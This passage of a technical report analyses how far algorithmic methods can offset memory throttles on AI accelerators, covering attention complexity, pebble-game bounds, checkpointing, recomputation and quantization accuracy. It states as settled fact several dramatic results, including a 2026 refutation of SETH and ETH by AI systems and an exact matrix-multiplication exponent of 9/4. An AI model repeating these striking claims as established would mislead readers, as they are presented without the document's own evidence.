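Alman and Song also gave a reason to think nobody can relax the condition on the entries. If the entries may be as large as a certain multiple of √(log N) and the error must be very small, no algorithm can approximate attention in N^(2−q) time for any fixed q above zero, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for v variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with at most k variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^v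 steps. Under SETH, no method is much faster when k is large: for every ε above zero, there is a k for which 2^((1−ε)v) steps are too few.

A chain of reductions links the puzzle to attention. If the rows of Q and K hold N vectors, the closest pairs produce the largest entries in the attention matrix, so a fast algorithm for attention could find close pairs quickly. Earlier work had shown that an algorithm that finds even approximately closest pairs much faster than quadratic time could also be used to solve k-SAT faster than SETH allows.

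SETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT for any fixed k, and even counts the solutions, in a time whose main factor is

2^(O(v log log v / √(log v)))

The exponent grows more slowly than v, which refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. OpenAI supplied a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes both, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. Within about a month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

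Alman and Song's theorem is still valid as an implication, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think that attention with larger entries is hard. A fast algorithm may still not exist. The refutation supplies a method for k-SAT, and the reductions don't turn it into a method for attention because they go from k-SAT to attention.

The new k-SAT algorithm also has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, and a version in an appendix is one below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm that refutes SETH is still an exhaustive search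 on any input a computer could hold. These figures apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, not to the later proofs.

The SETH-based hardness results limit running time, not memory traffic, so they matter less for memory throttles than they may seem to. With enough fast memory, for example, a fused kernel computes exact attention in quadratic time but moves only Nd words. Saha and Ye's bound on the traffic of exact attention does not depend on SETH.

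#### Which hardness results remain

Gupta and colleagues proved three hardness results for approximate attention, with different assumptions:

- **Head dimension of order log N.** Attention takes nearly quadratic time even if the entries are no larger than log 2, or about 0.69. This result assumes SETH.
- **Head dimension that is almost constant.** The dimension in this result grows as 2^(O(log* N)), where log* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to get down to 1. It is at most 5 for any N that could occur in practice. The entries may be as large as a power of N. This result also assumes SETH.
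- **Head dimension that is a power of N.** No algorithm is substantially faster than multiplying Q by the transpose of K with the best fast matrix multiplication. This result assumes the Generalized High-Dimensional Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which the refutation of SETH leaves untouched.

The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two sets of N vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector in one set has no 1 in the same position as some vector in the other. SETH implies that this takes nearly quadratic time once the dimension is a large enough multiple of log N, but the converse doesn't hold, so the problem may be hard even though SETH is false. Gupta and colleagues' result for dimensions of order log N is a proof that fast attention would solve orthogonal vectors quickly. Anyone who still believes that orthogonal vectors is hard can therefore still accept the result, though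 SETH was a major part of the evidence for that belief.

The surviving result is arguably the most relevant to real models, because a typical head dimension of 128 is much larger than log₂ N, which is 12 for a text of 4,096 tokens and 17 for one of 131,072. At those lengths, 128 is about N^0.58 and N^0.41.

Gupta and colleagues also found a faster algorithm for a constant head dimension d, which works with entries of any reasonable size. For each query, it discards the keys whose scores are too far below the highest to affect the answer. The remaining keys lie on one side of a plane, and a geometric data structure adds up their contributions without visiting each one. For N tokens, the algorithm takes about N^(2−1/d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1 this is almost linear. With d = 128 and a million tokens, N^(1/d) is 1.11, so the saving is about 10% before the logarithmic factors,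 which would far outweigh it.

### Building up sums piece by piece

A pebble-game bound can also be too high even for the algorithm it describes, because the original game doesn't let a program build up a sum piece by piece. *The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* changes the rules to allow this, and lets the program save a half-finished sum to slow memory and continue it later.

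Even in the small example of adding eight numbers in pairs with three red pebbles, the change cuts the number of moves from 15 to 11, because the program can add each result straight into the running total above it and write out less.

The gain is far larger for a family of graphs the paper constructs, in which every operation has at most two inputs. The original game needs traffic proportional to the size of the graph, while the new game needs only two transfers, one to read the input and one to write the output. Hong and Kung's method of cutting a run into phases can also fail under the new rules. For one graph, it gives a lower bound proportional to the number of operations, but a program with partial sums needs only eight transfers.

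Allowing partial sums saves little for the main operations in language models. When fast memory holds between m + 3 and 2m numbers, multiplying an m by m matrix by a vector can reach the compulsory m² + 2m transfers with partial sums, while the original game needs at least m² + 3m − 1. With m = 4,096, the difference is 0.02%. For matrix multiplication, the FFT and attention, the paper proves that the minimum is of the same order in both games. The proofs for matrix multiplication and attention count the arrows in the graph instead of the operations, and show that S values still can't support more than the usual number of products. Hong and Kung's own proof still works for the FFT because it limits only the values that enter a phase, not the results that leave it. Practical kernels already keep running sums in registers, so they would gain nothing more from this change.

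Finding the best order for an arbitrary graph remains intractable under the new rules. It is NP-hard to tell whether partial sums reduce a given graph's traffic at all. For a graph with n operations, it is also NP-hard to guarantee traffic within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum, for any ε above zero. Even that would be close to the weakest possible guarantee. The refutation of ETH does not change these results, because the intractability of NP-hard problems depends on whether P equals NP, which is still open.

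An AI system that rewrites programs can't rely on a general method for finding the best schedule for any given computation graph. This matters most for irregular computations, such as those with sparse matrices, where the amount of memory traffic that can still be avoided may be unknown.

### What each bound covers

The table sorts the main bounds by what a rewrite must change to avoid them. "Order" means the bound omits a constant factor.

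| Bound | Applies to | What could get below it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory traffic | every algorithm | a changed function or smaller inputs |
| Exact attention with S above d², order N²d²/S | every algorithm that computes all the scores | approximation, or keys with patterns that a program can exploit |
| Matrix multiplication, 2mnk/√S + mn | the schoolbook method | Strassen's method, for very large matrices |
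| Strassen's method, order (n/√S)^(log₂7) × S | Strassen's method | methods with a lower exponent |
| Fourier transform, order m log m / log S | the classical FFT | possibly OpenAI's 2026 algorithms |
| Approximate attention when the r by d matrix does not fit in fast memory | the polynomial method | any other approximation |
| Nearly quadratic time for approximate attention, small head dimension | nothing, since SETH is false | not applicable |
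| Matrix-multiplication time for approximate attention, head dimension a power of N | every algorithm, if high-dimensional orthogonal vectors is hard | a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors |

For throttles on matrix multiplication, a different algorithm could move less data than the schoolbook bound, but not less than the compulsory traffic. In the simulated prefill case with a 5 MB L2, the schoolbook method must move at least 610 MB to and from DRAM and the compulsory traffic is 235 MB, so no new algorithm could cut this traffic by more than a factor of 2.6. The gap is much wider between the L2 and the SMs, where the usual kernel moves about 6.4 GB. Strassen's method, the best-known alternative, removes only a few per cent of that, but nobody has proved that an undiscovered algorithm couldn't remove most of it. AI systems found better algorithms for the Fourier transform and k-SAT in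 a single month of 2026, after most experts had doubted for decades that any existed. A limit that holds only because no better algorithm is known is therefore much less secure than one set by compulsory traffic.

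## Recomputing values to save memory

A program that needs an intermediate result twice can keep it in fast memory, write it to slow memory and read it back, or discard it and compute it again. Recomputing saves space but takes extra arithmetic, which a memory throttle doesn't slow. Recomputing helps most in training, because a network then has to hold a very large number of intermediate results at once.

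### Checkpointing

A training step runs the layers in order in the forward pass and in reverse in the backward pass. The backward pass through a layer uses the results that layer produced in the forward pass. The first layer's results must stay in memory for almost the whole step, so a plain program stores the results of all n layers at once.

Checkpointing avoids this. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, took the idea from older work on automatic differentiation and made it work for deep networks in general:

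1. Divide the n layers into k segments.
2. In the forward pass, keep only the input to each segment (its checkpoint) and discard everything else.
3. In the backward pass, start with the last segment. Run it forward again from its checkpoint, this time keeping every layer's results.
4. Run the backward pass through that segment, discard its results and move to the segment before it.

Suppose a network has n layers and each layer's results take up one unit of memory. With k checkpoints, the program needs k units for the checkpoints and n/k for the segment it is working on. The total is smallest when k is √n, which gives 2√n. A 100-layer network with 1 GB of results per layer would need 20 GB instead of 100 GB. Each layer runs forward one extra time. Since the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, this makes a training step about a third longer.

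On a 1,000-layer image network, Chen and colleagues cut the memory from 48 GB to 7 GB. The formula would give a 16-fold saving if all layers were the same size. Because real layers differ in size, their planner adds up the sizes of the results as it goes through the network and places a checkpoint whenever the total passes a set budget. A programmer could rerun such a planner to fit whatever memory a throttle leaves.

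Repeating the checkpointing within each segment, at smaller and smaller scales, reduces the memory to about log₂ n units. For 1,000 layers that is 10 units instead of 63, but it could take up to ten extra forward passes and make the step more than four times as long.

If a training program no longer fits in throttled memory and has no other workaround, it can't run, so its throttled speed is zero. Checkpointing lets it run at three-quarters of its original speed, so the recovered share is 0.75. This counts as an offset because a chip with room for all the results would gain nothing from checkpointing. But the technique has been public for ten years, and a program that already uses it can't use it again to recover the loss.

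### Selective recomputation in transformers

Recomputing everything in a segment repeats compute-heavy operations, such as convolutions, along with lighter ones, such as normalisation. Chen and colleagues also suggested keeping the results of the compute-heavy operations and recomputing only the lighter ones. Selective recomputation applies this idea to transformers.

The following example is a new calculation. It takes a model with 80 layers, 64 attention heads of dimension 128 and a width of 8,192, which means that each token is a list of 8,192 numbers between layers. The model has about 64 billion weights and trains on one text of 4,096 tokens. A layer's input takes up 67 MB in 16-bit numbers. For the backward pass, a plain layer keeps the equivalent of 16 arrays of that size:

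- the inputs and outputs of two normalisations (4)
- the queries, keys and values (3)
- the output of attention (1)
- the wide middle of the feed-forward step, before and after its nonlinear function (8)

It also keeps the softmax weights, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each head, which add 2.1 GB per layer.

| Results kept for the backward pass | Memory | Extra arithmetic per step |
|---|---|---|
| All | 258 GB | none |
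| All except the softmax weights | 86 GB | 1.3% |
| The same, without the outputs of normalisation and the nonlinear function | 54 GB | 1.3% |
| The input to every second layer | 5 GB | 35% |

Two-thirds of the memory goes to softmax weights that take little arithmetic to recompute. FlashAttention already recomputes them in its backward pass, so for one head it can store 16 KB of row statistics instead of the 34 MB weight matrix. Attention normally takes two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Recomputing the scores adds a seventh, or 17% more arithmetic, which is close to the 13% that Dao and colleagues reported.

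Recomputation can't shrink the weights or the other data that training keeps for each weight. A common setup stores 16-bit weights and gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights and two 32-bit running averages, which take 16 bytes per weight, or about 1 TB for this model. Going from the first row of the table to the last therefore reduces total memory by only about a fifth with one text at a time, but from 5.2 TB to 1.1 TB with 16 texts at once.

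### When recomputing is faster than fetching

The ridge point gives a rough rule for when to recompute. The A100 does about 200 operations in the time its DRAM delivers one byte, so recomputing a result is faster than fetching it if the recomputation takes fewer than about 200 operations per byte. The threshold rises to about 1,600 if DRAM bandwidth is cut to an eighth. For data fetched from the host computer over PCIe, it is about 9,900.

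The costs in this table are also new calculations. The third row uses the 80-layer model above, without its softmax weights.

| Result | Operations per byte to recompute |
|---|---|
| Output of a simple nonlinear function | roughly 5 |
| Attention score, head dimension 128 | 128 |
| All the results of one layer | 6,700 |
| KV cache of Llama-3-70B, recomputed from the text | 430,000 |

Recomputing attention scores is below the threshold even on the full chip, which helps explain why FlashAttention was faster without any throttle. Recomputing a whole layer is far above it, even with an eighth of the DRAM bandwidth. However, the computation per byte grows with the width of the model, and at a width of 1,024 it would be below 1,600.

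The rule is only rough because a chip can overlap arithmetic with data movement. Any recomputation slows down a compute-bound program, but it adds no time to a memory-bound one until the arithmetic units are fully busy. Suppose a bandwidth throttle leaves those units idle half the time. If all the program's traffic were attention scores, recomputing some of them could shorten the run by about 46%. The gain would be only about 10% if the traffic were whole-layer results, which take 6,700 operations per byte to recompute.

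Overlap also makes it more attractive to send a layer's results to the host computer and fetch them later. For the 80-layer model, perfectly overlapped transfers would lengthen a training step by about a sixth, compared with a third for full checkpointing. However, chips that share a host's memory may not get the full speed of their links. Chen and colleagues also point out that recomputation leaves the link free for other traffic. A program can combine the two methods.

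### Lower bounds that allow recomputation

For matrix multiplication, recomputation doesn't reduce memory traffic by much, if at all. Hong and Kung's lower bound on traffic for the schoolbook method also applies to programs that recompute values.

Bilardi and De Stefani proved the first tight lower bound on memory traffic for Strassen's method that covers programs that recompute values. A known program comes within a constant factor of this bound without recomputing anything, so recomputation can reduce the traffic by at most that factor.

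Practical programs usually apply Strassen's method to large blocks and switch to the schoolbook method for smaller ones. De Stefani (2019), in *The I/O complexity of hybrid algorithms for square matrix multiplication*, extended the result to these hybrids. If the program switches at blocks of side n₀, and n₀ is larger than √S, the minimum traffic is of order

(n/n₀)^(log₂7) × n₀³/√S

This is the number of small products multiplied by the memory traffic the schoolbook method needs for each. The hybrid bounds also hold for programs that recompute values, and for programs that switch to the schoolbook method at different sizes in different parts of the matrix.

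Neither result covers every fast method. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, down from the earlier record of just under 2.3714. The methods that reach 9/4 have different computation graphs from Strassen's, so these bounds don't apply to them.

On some other graphs, such as attention in training, recomputation does reduce traffic. A program needs each score once to compute the layer's output, and again after the rest of the network has run. If it can't recompute the scores, it has to write nearly all N² of them to slow memory and read them back. FlashAttention, which recomputes them, moves less data when S is well above d².

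Bilardi and De Stefani also cite a result that, for some algorithms, a single schedule can be optimal across memory hierarchies with different access times only if it recomputes values. A program limited to computing each value once might therefore need a different schedule for each setting of a run-time throttle.

### Williams's theorem

If running time doesn't matter, recomputation can save far more memory than checkpointing does. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine (a theoretical computer that reads and writes several tapes, moving at most one cell per step) can run in memory of order √(t log t). The best previous bound, from the 1970s, was of order t/log t.

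The proof turns the computation into a tree:

1. Cut the run into time blocks of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells, arranged so that each tape head stays in one tape block throughout a time block.
2. Find the earlier time blocks that each one depends on. There are only a few: the one just before it, and those that last used the tape blocks it reads.
3. Put the final time block at the root of a tree, the blocks it depends on below it, and so on down to the input. The tree has at most about t/b levels. A time block that several others need appears in several places, and the program recomputes it each time.
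4. Evaluate the root.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree holds about b cells of results at each level, or t cells in total, so it saves no memory. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz reuses the same cells at every level. It adds new results to whatever the cells already contain and subtracts them later. It needs space of order b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

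The simulation is extremely slow. To add results to cells that are already in use, the algorithm has to replace each block's function with a polynomial, and Williams notes that evaluating the polynomial at one point takes 2^Θ(b) time. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of the whole simulation as 2^O(√(t log t)). Ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10,000 steps would need only about 365 cells but would take about 10^110 steps, while the A100 does about 3 × 10^14 operations a second.

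The theorem's memory bound also covers only working memory, not the space that holds the input. The simulation rereads the input every time it reaches the bottom of the tree, so memory traffic would be enormous too unless the input fits in fast memory.

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the time to 2^O(√t) by borrowing memory that is full of other data and restoring its contents afterwards. For 10,000 steps, that is still about 10^30 steps, again ignoring constants. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) also uses borrowed memory to evaluate trees, in time polynomial in the size of the input. But the input to Williams's tree problem is exponentially large in √t, so a polynomial-time method doesn't make the simulation practical.

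Williams asked whether a milder trade is possible, one that saves less space but adds much less time. One reason for doubt was that a fast way to evaluate certain polynomials would have refuted SETH. SETH is now known to be false, so that reason no longer holds, but the refutation doesn't by itself prove that the trade is possible.

Unlike a tape machine, a real chip can jump to any address in memory. Williams's theorem still covers programs whose memory accesses are easy to work out in advance, as in ordinary matrix multiplication. For other programs, Henzinger and colleagues describe a September 2026 result from OpenAI showing that T steps of a random-access machine can be simulated in roughly T^(4/5) space. Williams (2026) has announced further extensions with Danil Sibgatullin in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*.

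The Cook–Mertz algorithm also uses less space than pebble games allow. A pebble game needs a separate pebble for each value, but this algorithm stores several values on top of one another in the same memory cells. Some programs can therefore use less memory than the minimum number of pebbles implies. On a throttled chip, however, the usable savings come from methods like checkpointing, which repeats the forward pass once.

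### Why decode gains little

A model that is only producing text has no backward pass, so it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Chen and colleagues note that reusing memory this way makes the space needed for intermediate results nearly independent of the number of layers. Checkpointing would therefore save almost no additional memory.

Decode has to reread the model's weights for every token, and no short computation can regenerate them because they are the product of the whole training run. A program can recompute the KV cache, but this is much slower than fetching it from the host computer. For each token of earlier text, Llama-3-70B stores 328 KB of keys and values, which an A100 could fetch from the host in about 10 microseconds. Recomputing them takes about 140 billion operations, or 450 microseconds at peak speed.

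Storing each layer's input and recomputing only the keys and values would take less arithmetic but increase memory traffic. In Llama-3-70B, a token's input to a layer is 8,192 numbers, while its keys and values together are only 2,048. An A100 decoding a single conversation has many arithmetic units idle while the weights load, but there is nothing useful to recompute on them.

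## Quantization and the number of bits moved

No short computation can regenerate a model's weights, but a program can use quantization to store each weight in fewer bits, rounding it to one of a small set of values. Weights usually start in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and many models now run with weights of about 4 bits.

### Words and bits

The traffic bounds for matrix multiplication and attention are stated in words of any length, so using shorter words reduces the bytes moved without contradicting the bounds. It also raises S, the number of words that fit in fast memory. If every number in a matrix multiplication shrinks from 16 bits to 4, the main term of the bound, measured in bytes, falls by a factor of eight. A factor of four comes from the shorter words, and a factor of two comes from the doubling of √S.

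In practice the running sums need more precision than the inputs. Chen, Demmel and colleagues (2022), in *Communication Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved a bound that gives each array its own precision. For an ordinary matrix multiplication with inputs of p_A and p_B bits, outputs of p_C bits and F bits of fast memory, it becomes

traffic in bits ≥ 2mnk × √(p_A × p_B × p_C / F) − 2F

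Using a quarter as many bits per number for the weights alone halves the main term, and doing so for both inputs divides it by four. Each array's compulsory traffic falls in direct proportion to its bits per number.

A program can save some bits without rounding. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of the Llama 3 models take up 16 bits each but contain only about 10.5 bits of information. Ordinary lossless compression could therefore cut weight traffic by a factor of about 1.5 without changing any answer, if the chip can decompress the weights as fast as they arrive.

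### Weights, activations and the KV cache

The simplest form of quantization changes only the weights. The chip loads them in compressed form, unpacks them to 16 bits and multiplies as before. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) notes that using R bits per weight cuts storage and bandwidth needs by a factor of 16/R. Unpacking has to be fast because it happens at every use, while compression happens only once and can be slow.

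Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, change with every input, so the chip has to round them as it runs. Quantizing them matters most in prefill, where they make up a large part of the traffic. It also lets the chip use faster low-precision multipliers. The KV cache falls between weights and activations because the chip writes each entry once and then rereads it for every later token.

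Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 when the weights, activations and KV cache all use 4 bits. *ReQAT* (2026) lists both among the common settings for deployed models.

Which numbers to quantize depends on which ones dominate the traffic. In the decode step that Ma and Forzani modelled for Llama-3-70B, with 128 conversations, each layer reads about 1.7 GB of weights and 1.1 GB of KV cache. Cutting the weights to 4.5 bits reduces the total by a factor of only 1.8. Cutting the cache to 5 bits as well brings the factor to 3.4. (A developer can also shrink the cache by changing the model's attention.)

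### Block formats and their true size

Four bits can encode only 16 values. The common 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. Weights vary far more in size than these values do, so block formats give each small group of numbers a shared scale factor.

Suppose a block contains 0.75, −0.26, 0.04 and 0.43. The largest should map to 6, so the scale is 0.75/6 = 0.125. Dividing by the scale gives 6, −2.08, 0.32 and 3.44, which round to 6, −2, 0.5 and 3. Multiplying by the scale gives 0.75, −0.25, 0.0625 and 0.375. The 0.75 is recovered exactly, but the 0.04 is off by more than half its value.

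NVFP4, Nvidia's version, stores an 8-bit scale for each block of 16 numbers, so its true width is 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per number (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026, *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication I*). MXFP4, an open standard, stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers. KV-cache methods often use integers with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group of 32. *InnerQ* (2026) counts both when it compares the true widths of these methods.

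| Format | Nominal bits | Shared bits per block | True bits | Cut from 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 8 | 8 per 32 numbers | 8.25 | 1.9-fold |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 8 per 16 numbers | 4.5 | 3.6-fold |
| MXFP4 | 4 | 8 per 32 numbers | 4.25 | 3.8-fold |
| 4-bit integers with scale and offset | 4 | 32 per 32 numbers | 5 | 3.2-fold |
| 2-bit integers with scale and offset | 2 | 32 per 32 numbers | 3 | 5.3-fold |

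Some methods also leave part of the data uncompressed. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) keeps the first 64 tokens and the latest 256 in full precision during reasoning tests. This raises the average from 1 bit per value to about 2.2 for a text of 4,096 tokens, but to less than 1.1 for 65,536 tokens.

### How much of a throttle this cancels

When a BF16 model decodes one short conversation, converting its weights to NVFP4 cuts memory traffic 3.6-fold. The model then runs as fast with 437 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth as it did with the A100's 1,555 GB/s. The conversion therefore recovers all the speed lost to a 3.6-fold bandwidth cut, a recovered share of 1. After an eightfold bandwidth cut, it returns the model to 44% of its original speed, a recovered share of 0.37. As in the earlier example of 4-bit weights, all of this recovery is reserve.

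Prefill is different because the unthrottled kernel is compute-bound. The table is a new calculation that applies 4.5-bit numbers to the simulated prefill multiplication, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and ignoring unpacking time. In the first column of speeds, the L2 row comes from Ma and Forzani's result and the other two rows come from the earlier bounds.

| Throttle on prefill | Speed with 16-bit inputs | 4.5-bit weights | 4.5-bit weights and activations |
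|---|---|---|---|
| L2 bandwidth cut to an eighth | 34% | 53% | 100% |
| Shared-memory ports cut to an eighth | 25% | 39% | 89% |
| L2 capacity and DRAM bandwidth both cut to an eighth | 42% | 69% | 100% |

Reordering the operations could recover little of the loss from the port throttle and could not fully offset the combined throttle. Quantization recovers most or all of the loss in each case, and the gain is a true offset as long as the arithmetic stays at 16 bits. However, unpacking adds substantial work because every group of threads that reads a packed number has to unpack it.

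If the program also did its arithmetic in 4 bits, the unthrottled chip would speed up too, and the throttled chip would fall behind again. The A100 multiplies 4-bit integers four times as fast as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4) directly.

### Accuracy with fewer bits per weight

Quantizing a model to 8 bits reduces its quality only slightly. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) treats 8-bit models as nearly lossless and studies only 4-bit ones. The loss at 4 bits depends on the model and on how carefully its developers quantize it.

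In one of the better results, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) kept 99.8% of the BF16 model's median benchmark accuracy within an average budget of 4.75 bits. A search program chose NVFP4, 8-bit or 16-bit precision for each operation. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia compared rules for choosing block scales. FP4 has a wide gap between 4 and 6, so one rule scales a block's largest number to 4 instead of 6 when that gives a smaller error. This cut the median squared error by 16.4% across 49,152 weight matrices.

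Simpler quantization methods lose more accuracy. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) tested several on openPangu-Embedded-7B. Most caused a noticeable drop with 4-bit weights, even when activations stayed at 16 bits. Cutting the activations to 8 bits made little further difference.

Below 4 bits, the choice of quantization method matters even more. Lifar and colleagues measured the perplexity of the open model Qwen3-8B, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Plain rounding takes each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ, a standard method, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. WaterSIC also gives more bits to the weights that matter more, and its figures here include the effect of briefly tuning the scales.

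| Average bits per weight | Plain rounding | GPTQ | WaterSIC with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.73 | 9.73 | 9.73 |
| 4.125 | 10.30 | 10.10 | 9.67 |
| 3.125 | 16.30 | 12.77 | 9.73 |
| 2.125 | 20 billion | 57.51 | 10.18 |

WaterSIC's 3-bit model matches the original on this text. Smaller models degrade more. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity rises from 9.76 to 10.45 at 3 bits and to 13.59 at 2 bits. WaterSIC stores weights in variable-length codes, and Lifar and colleagues did not measure how fast a GPU could unpack them.

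Losses on harder tasks may not show up in perplexity. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts. With 3 bits per expert weight, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 72.7 to 70.9. With 2 bits, it fell to 58.7, or to 62.6 when more important experts got more bits.

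Quantization can also lengthen the output of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Quantizing the weights to 3 bits with a method called AWQ cut accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened the average chain of thought from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Such weights reduce traffic per token about fivefold, but the model writes 4.5 times as many tokens, so traffic per answer hardly falls. A recovered share calculated in tokens per second would not account for the extra tokens.

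Quantizing weights, activations and the KV cache together reduces accuracy most in small models. With all three at 4 bits (W4A4KV4), the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen fell from 21.67 to 10.00 on AIME-120, a set of competition problems, according to *PhaseQuant* (2026). Quantization-aware training, which continues training while imitating the rounding, can recover some of the lost accuracy. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) used it to raise the average score of a W4A4KV4 version of Qwen3-4B from 58.28% to 60.78%.

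### Training in 4 bits

Low precision is riskier in training because rounding errors can build up over many steps. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed close to that of an 8-bit run, with a small gap late in training. The model matched the 8-bit one on most tasks and was slightly behind in coding.

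In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit recipes with BF16 on two models, each trained on a trillion tokens. With their best recipe, the final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both runs kept the last 15% of layers in BF16. When the researchers quantized every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens.

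Weaker recipes often looked better early on, and the ranking settled only well past 150 billion tokens. An AI system adapting its own training to a throttle therefore could not rely on short trials. Quantizing the multiplications also does not shrink the 32-bit weights and averages that a common training setup keeps, so it helps more with a throttle on bandwidth than with one on DRAM capacity.

### Accuracy with a smaller KV cache

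*Kitty* (2025) concludes that a 4-bit KV cache largely preserves accuracy, but that existing 2-bit methods substantially reduce it on reasoning tasks. *MixKVQ* (2025) reports less reassuring results for 4 bits, from tests of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME competition problems, MATH-500, science questions and programming.

| KV-cache method | Nominal bits | AIME 2024–2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
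|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 46.7 | 52.1 |
| KIVI | 4 | 36.7 | 47.4 |
| MixKVQ | 3.4 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| KIVI | 2 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KVQuant | 2 | 1.7 | 17.7 |

The two AIME contests have 60 problems, so KIVI's ten-point loss at 4 bits is six problems. But the average over all four benchmarks also fell by almost five points. Both works find that precision should go where it most affects accuracy. *Kitty* recovers most of the 2-bit loss by storing 12.5% to 25% of the key channels (positions in the key lists) more precisely.

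Quantizing the KV cache reduces accuracy most on long texts and in small models. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) tested the retrieval of several facts from long texts. With KIVI at 4 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 100 and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.0. An 8-bit cache can also reduce accuracy. When openPangu-Embedded-7B was quantized with GPTQ, adding an 8-bit cache lowered the share of accuracy preserved from 97.0% to 95.3%.

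In 2026, researchers tried using one bit per number or less. Dzikanyanga, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *High-accuracy Low-Bit KV-Cache Quantization via Local Distribution Restoration*, found that a 1-bit cache cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the long-text benchmark RULER from 84.2% to 47.8%. They then added a step that detects when the errors are likely to change the next token and corrects the scores of the leading candidates, which raised accuracy to 83.2% with a modest slowdown. *LoopVQ* (2026) compresses groups of numbers together and, in its best version, nearly matches BF16 on general benchmarks at half a bit per number. This result is for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, so it may not carry over to other models.

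A smaller cache also helps when a throttle limits memory capacity. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found that compressing the cache of Qwen3 models improved the best accuracy available for a given amount of memory, especially below 10 GB. This held even when the weights were already stored in 4 bits.

### What open models ship in

Developers have already taken much of the savings available from quantization. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* ships with MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, and the company used quantization-aware training to prepare the model for these formats. NVIDIA lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 104 billion. The weights used for each token would take up 208 GB in BF16, compared with about 55 GB if all of them were in MXFP4.

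DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores its experts in 4 bits (FP4) and its other parameters in 8, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* page. *deepseek v4*, a documentation page for the serving program vLLM, lists 4-bit experts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 8-bit experts for its base model, the version before final training. Because the released models' experts are already in 4 bits, an operator facing a bandwidth throttle can't offset it by reducing them from 16 bits to 4.

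The next reduction is smaller and riskier. *Kimi K2.5 P48 NVFP4 W4A4 Preview* combines NVFP4 with sparsity, setting half the weights in most experts to zero, for an effective precision of about 2 bits per weight. Including the scales and the positions of the remaining weights, the total is at least 2.5 bits, which would cut traffic by a factor of at most 1.7 compared with MXFP4. The release is a preview, and its benchmark results may still change.

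### Proved limits on precision

Rate-distortion theory studies how much error a given number of bits must cause. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2024), in *Optimal Quantization for Matrix Multiplication*, proved such a limit for the product of two large matrices whose entries are independent and follow a normal distribution. With R bits per entry, the mean squared error, relative to the mean square of the exact product, is at least

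2^(−2R) if only one matrix is compressed

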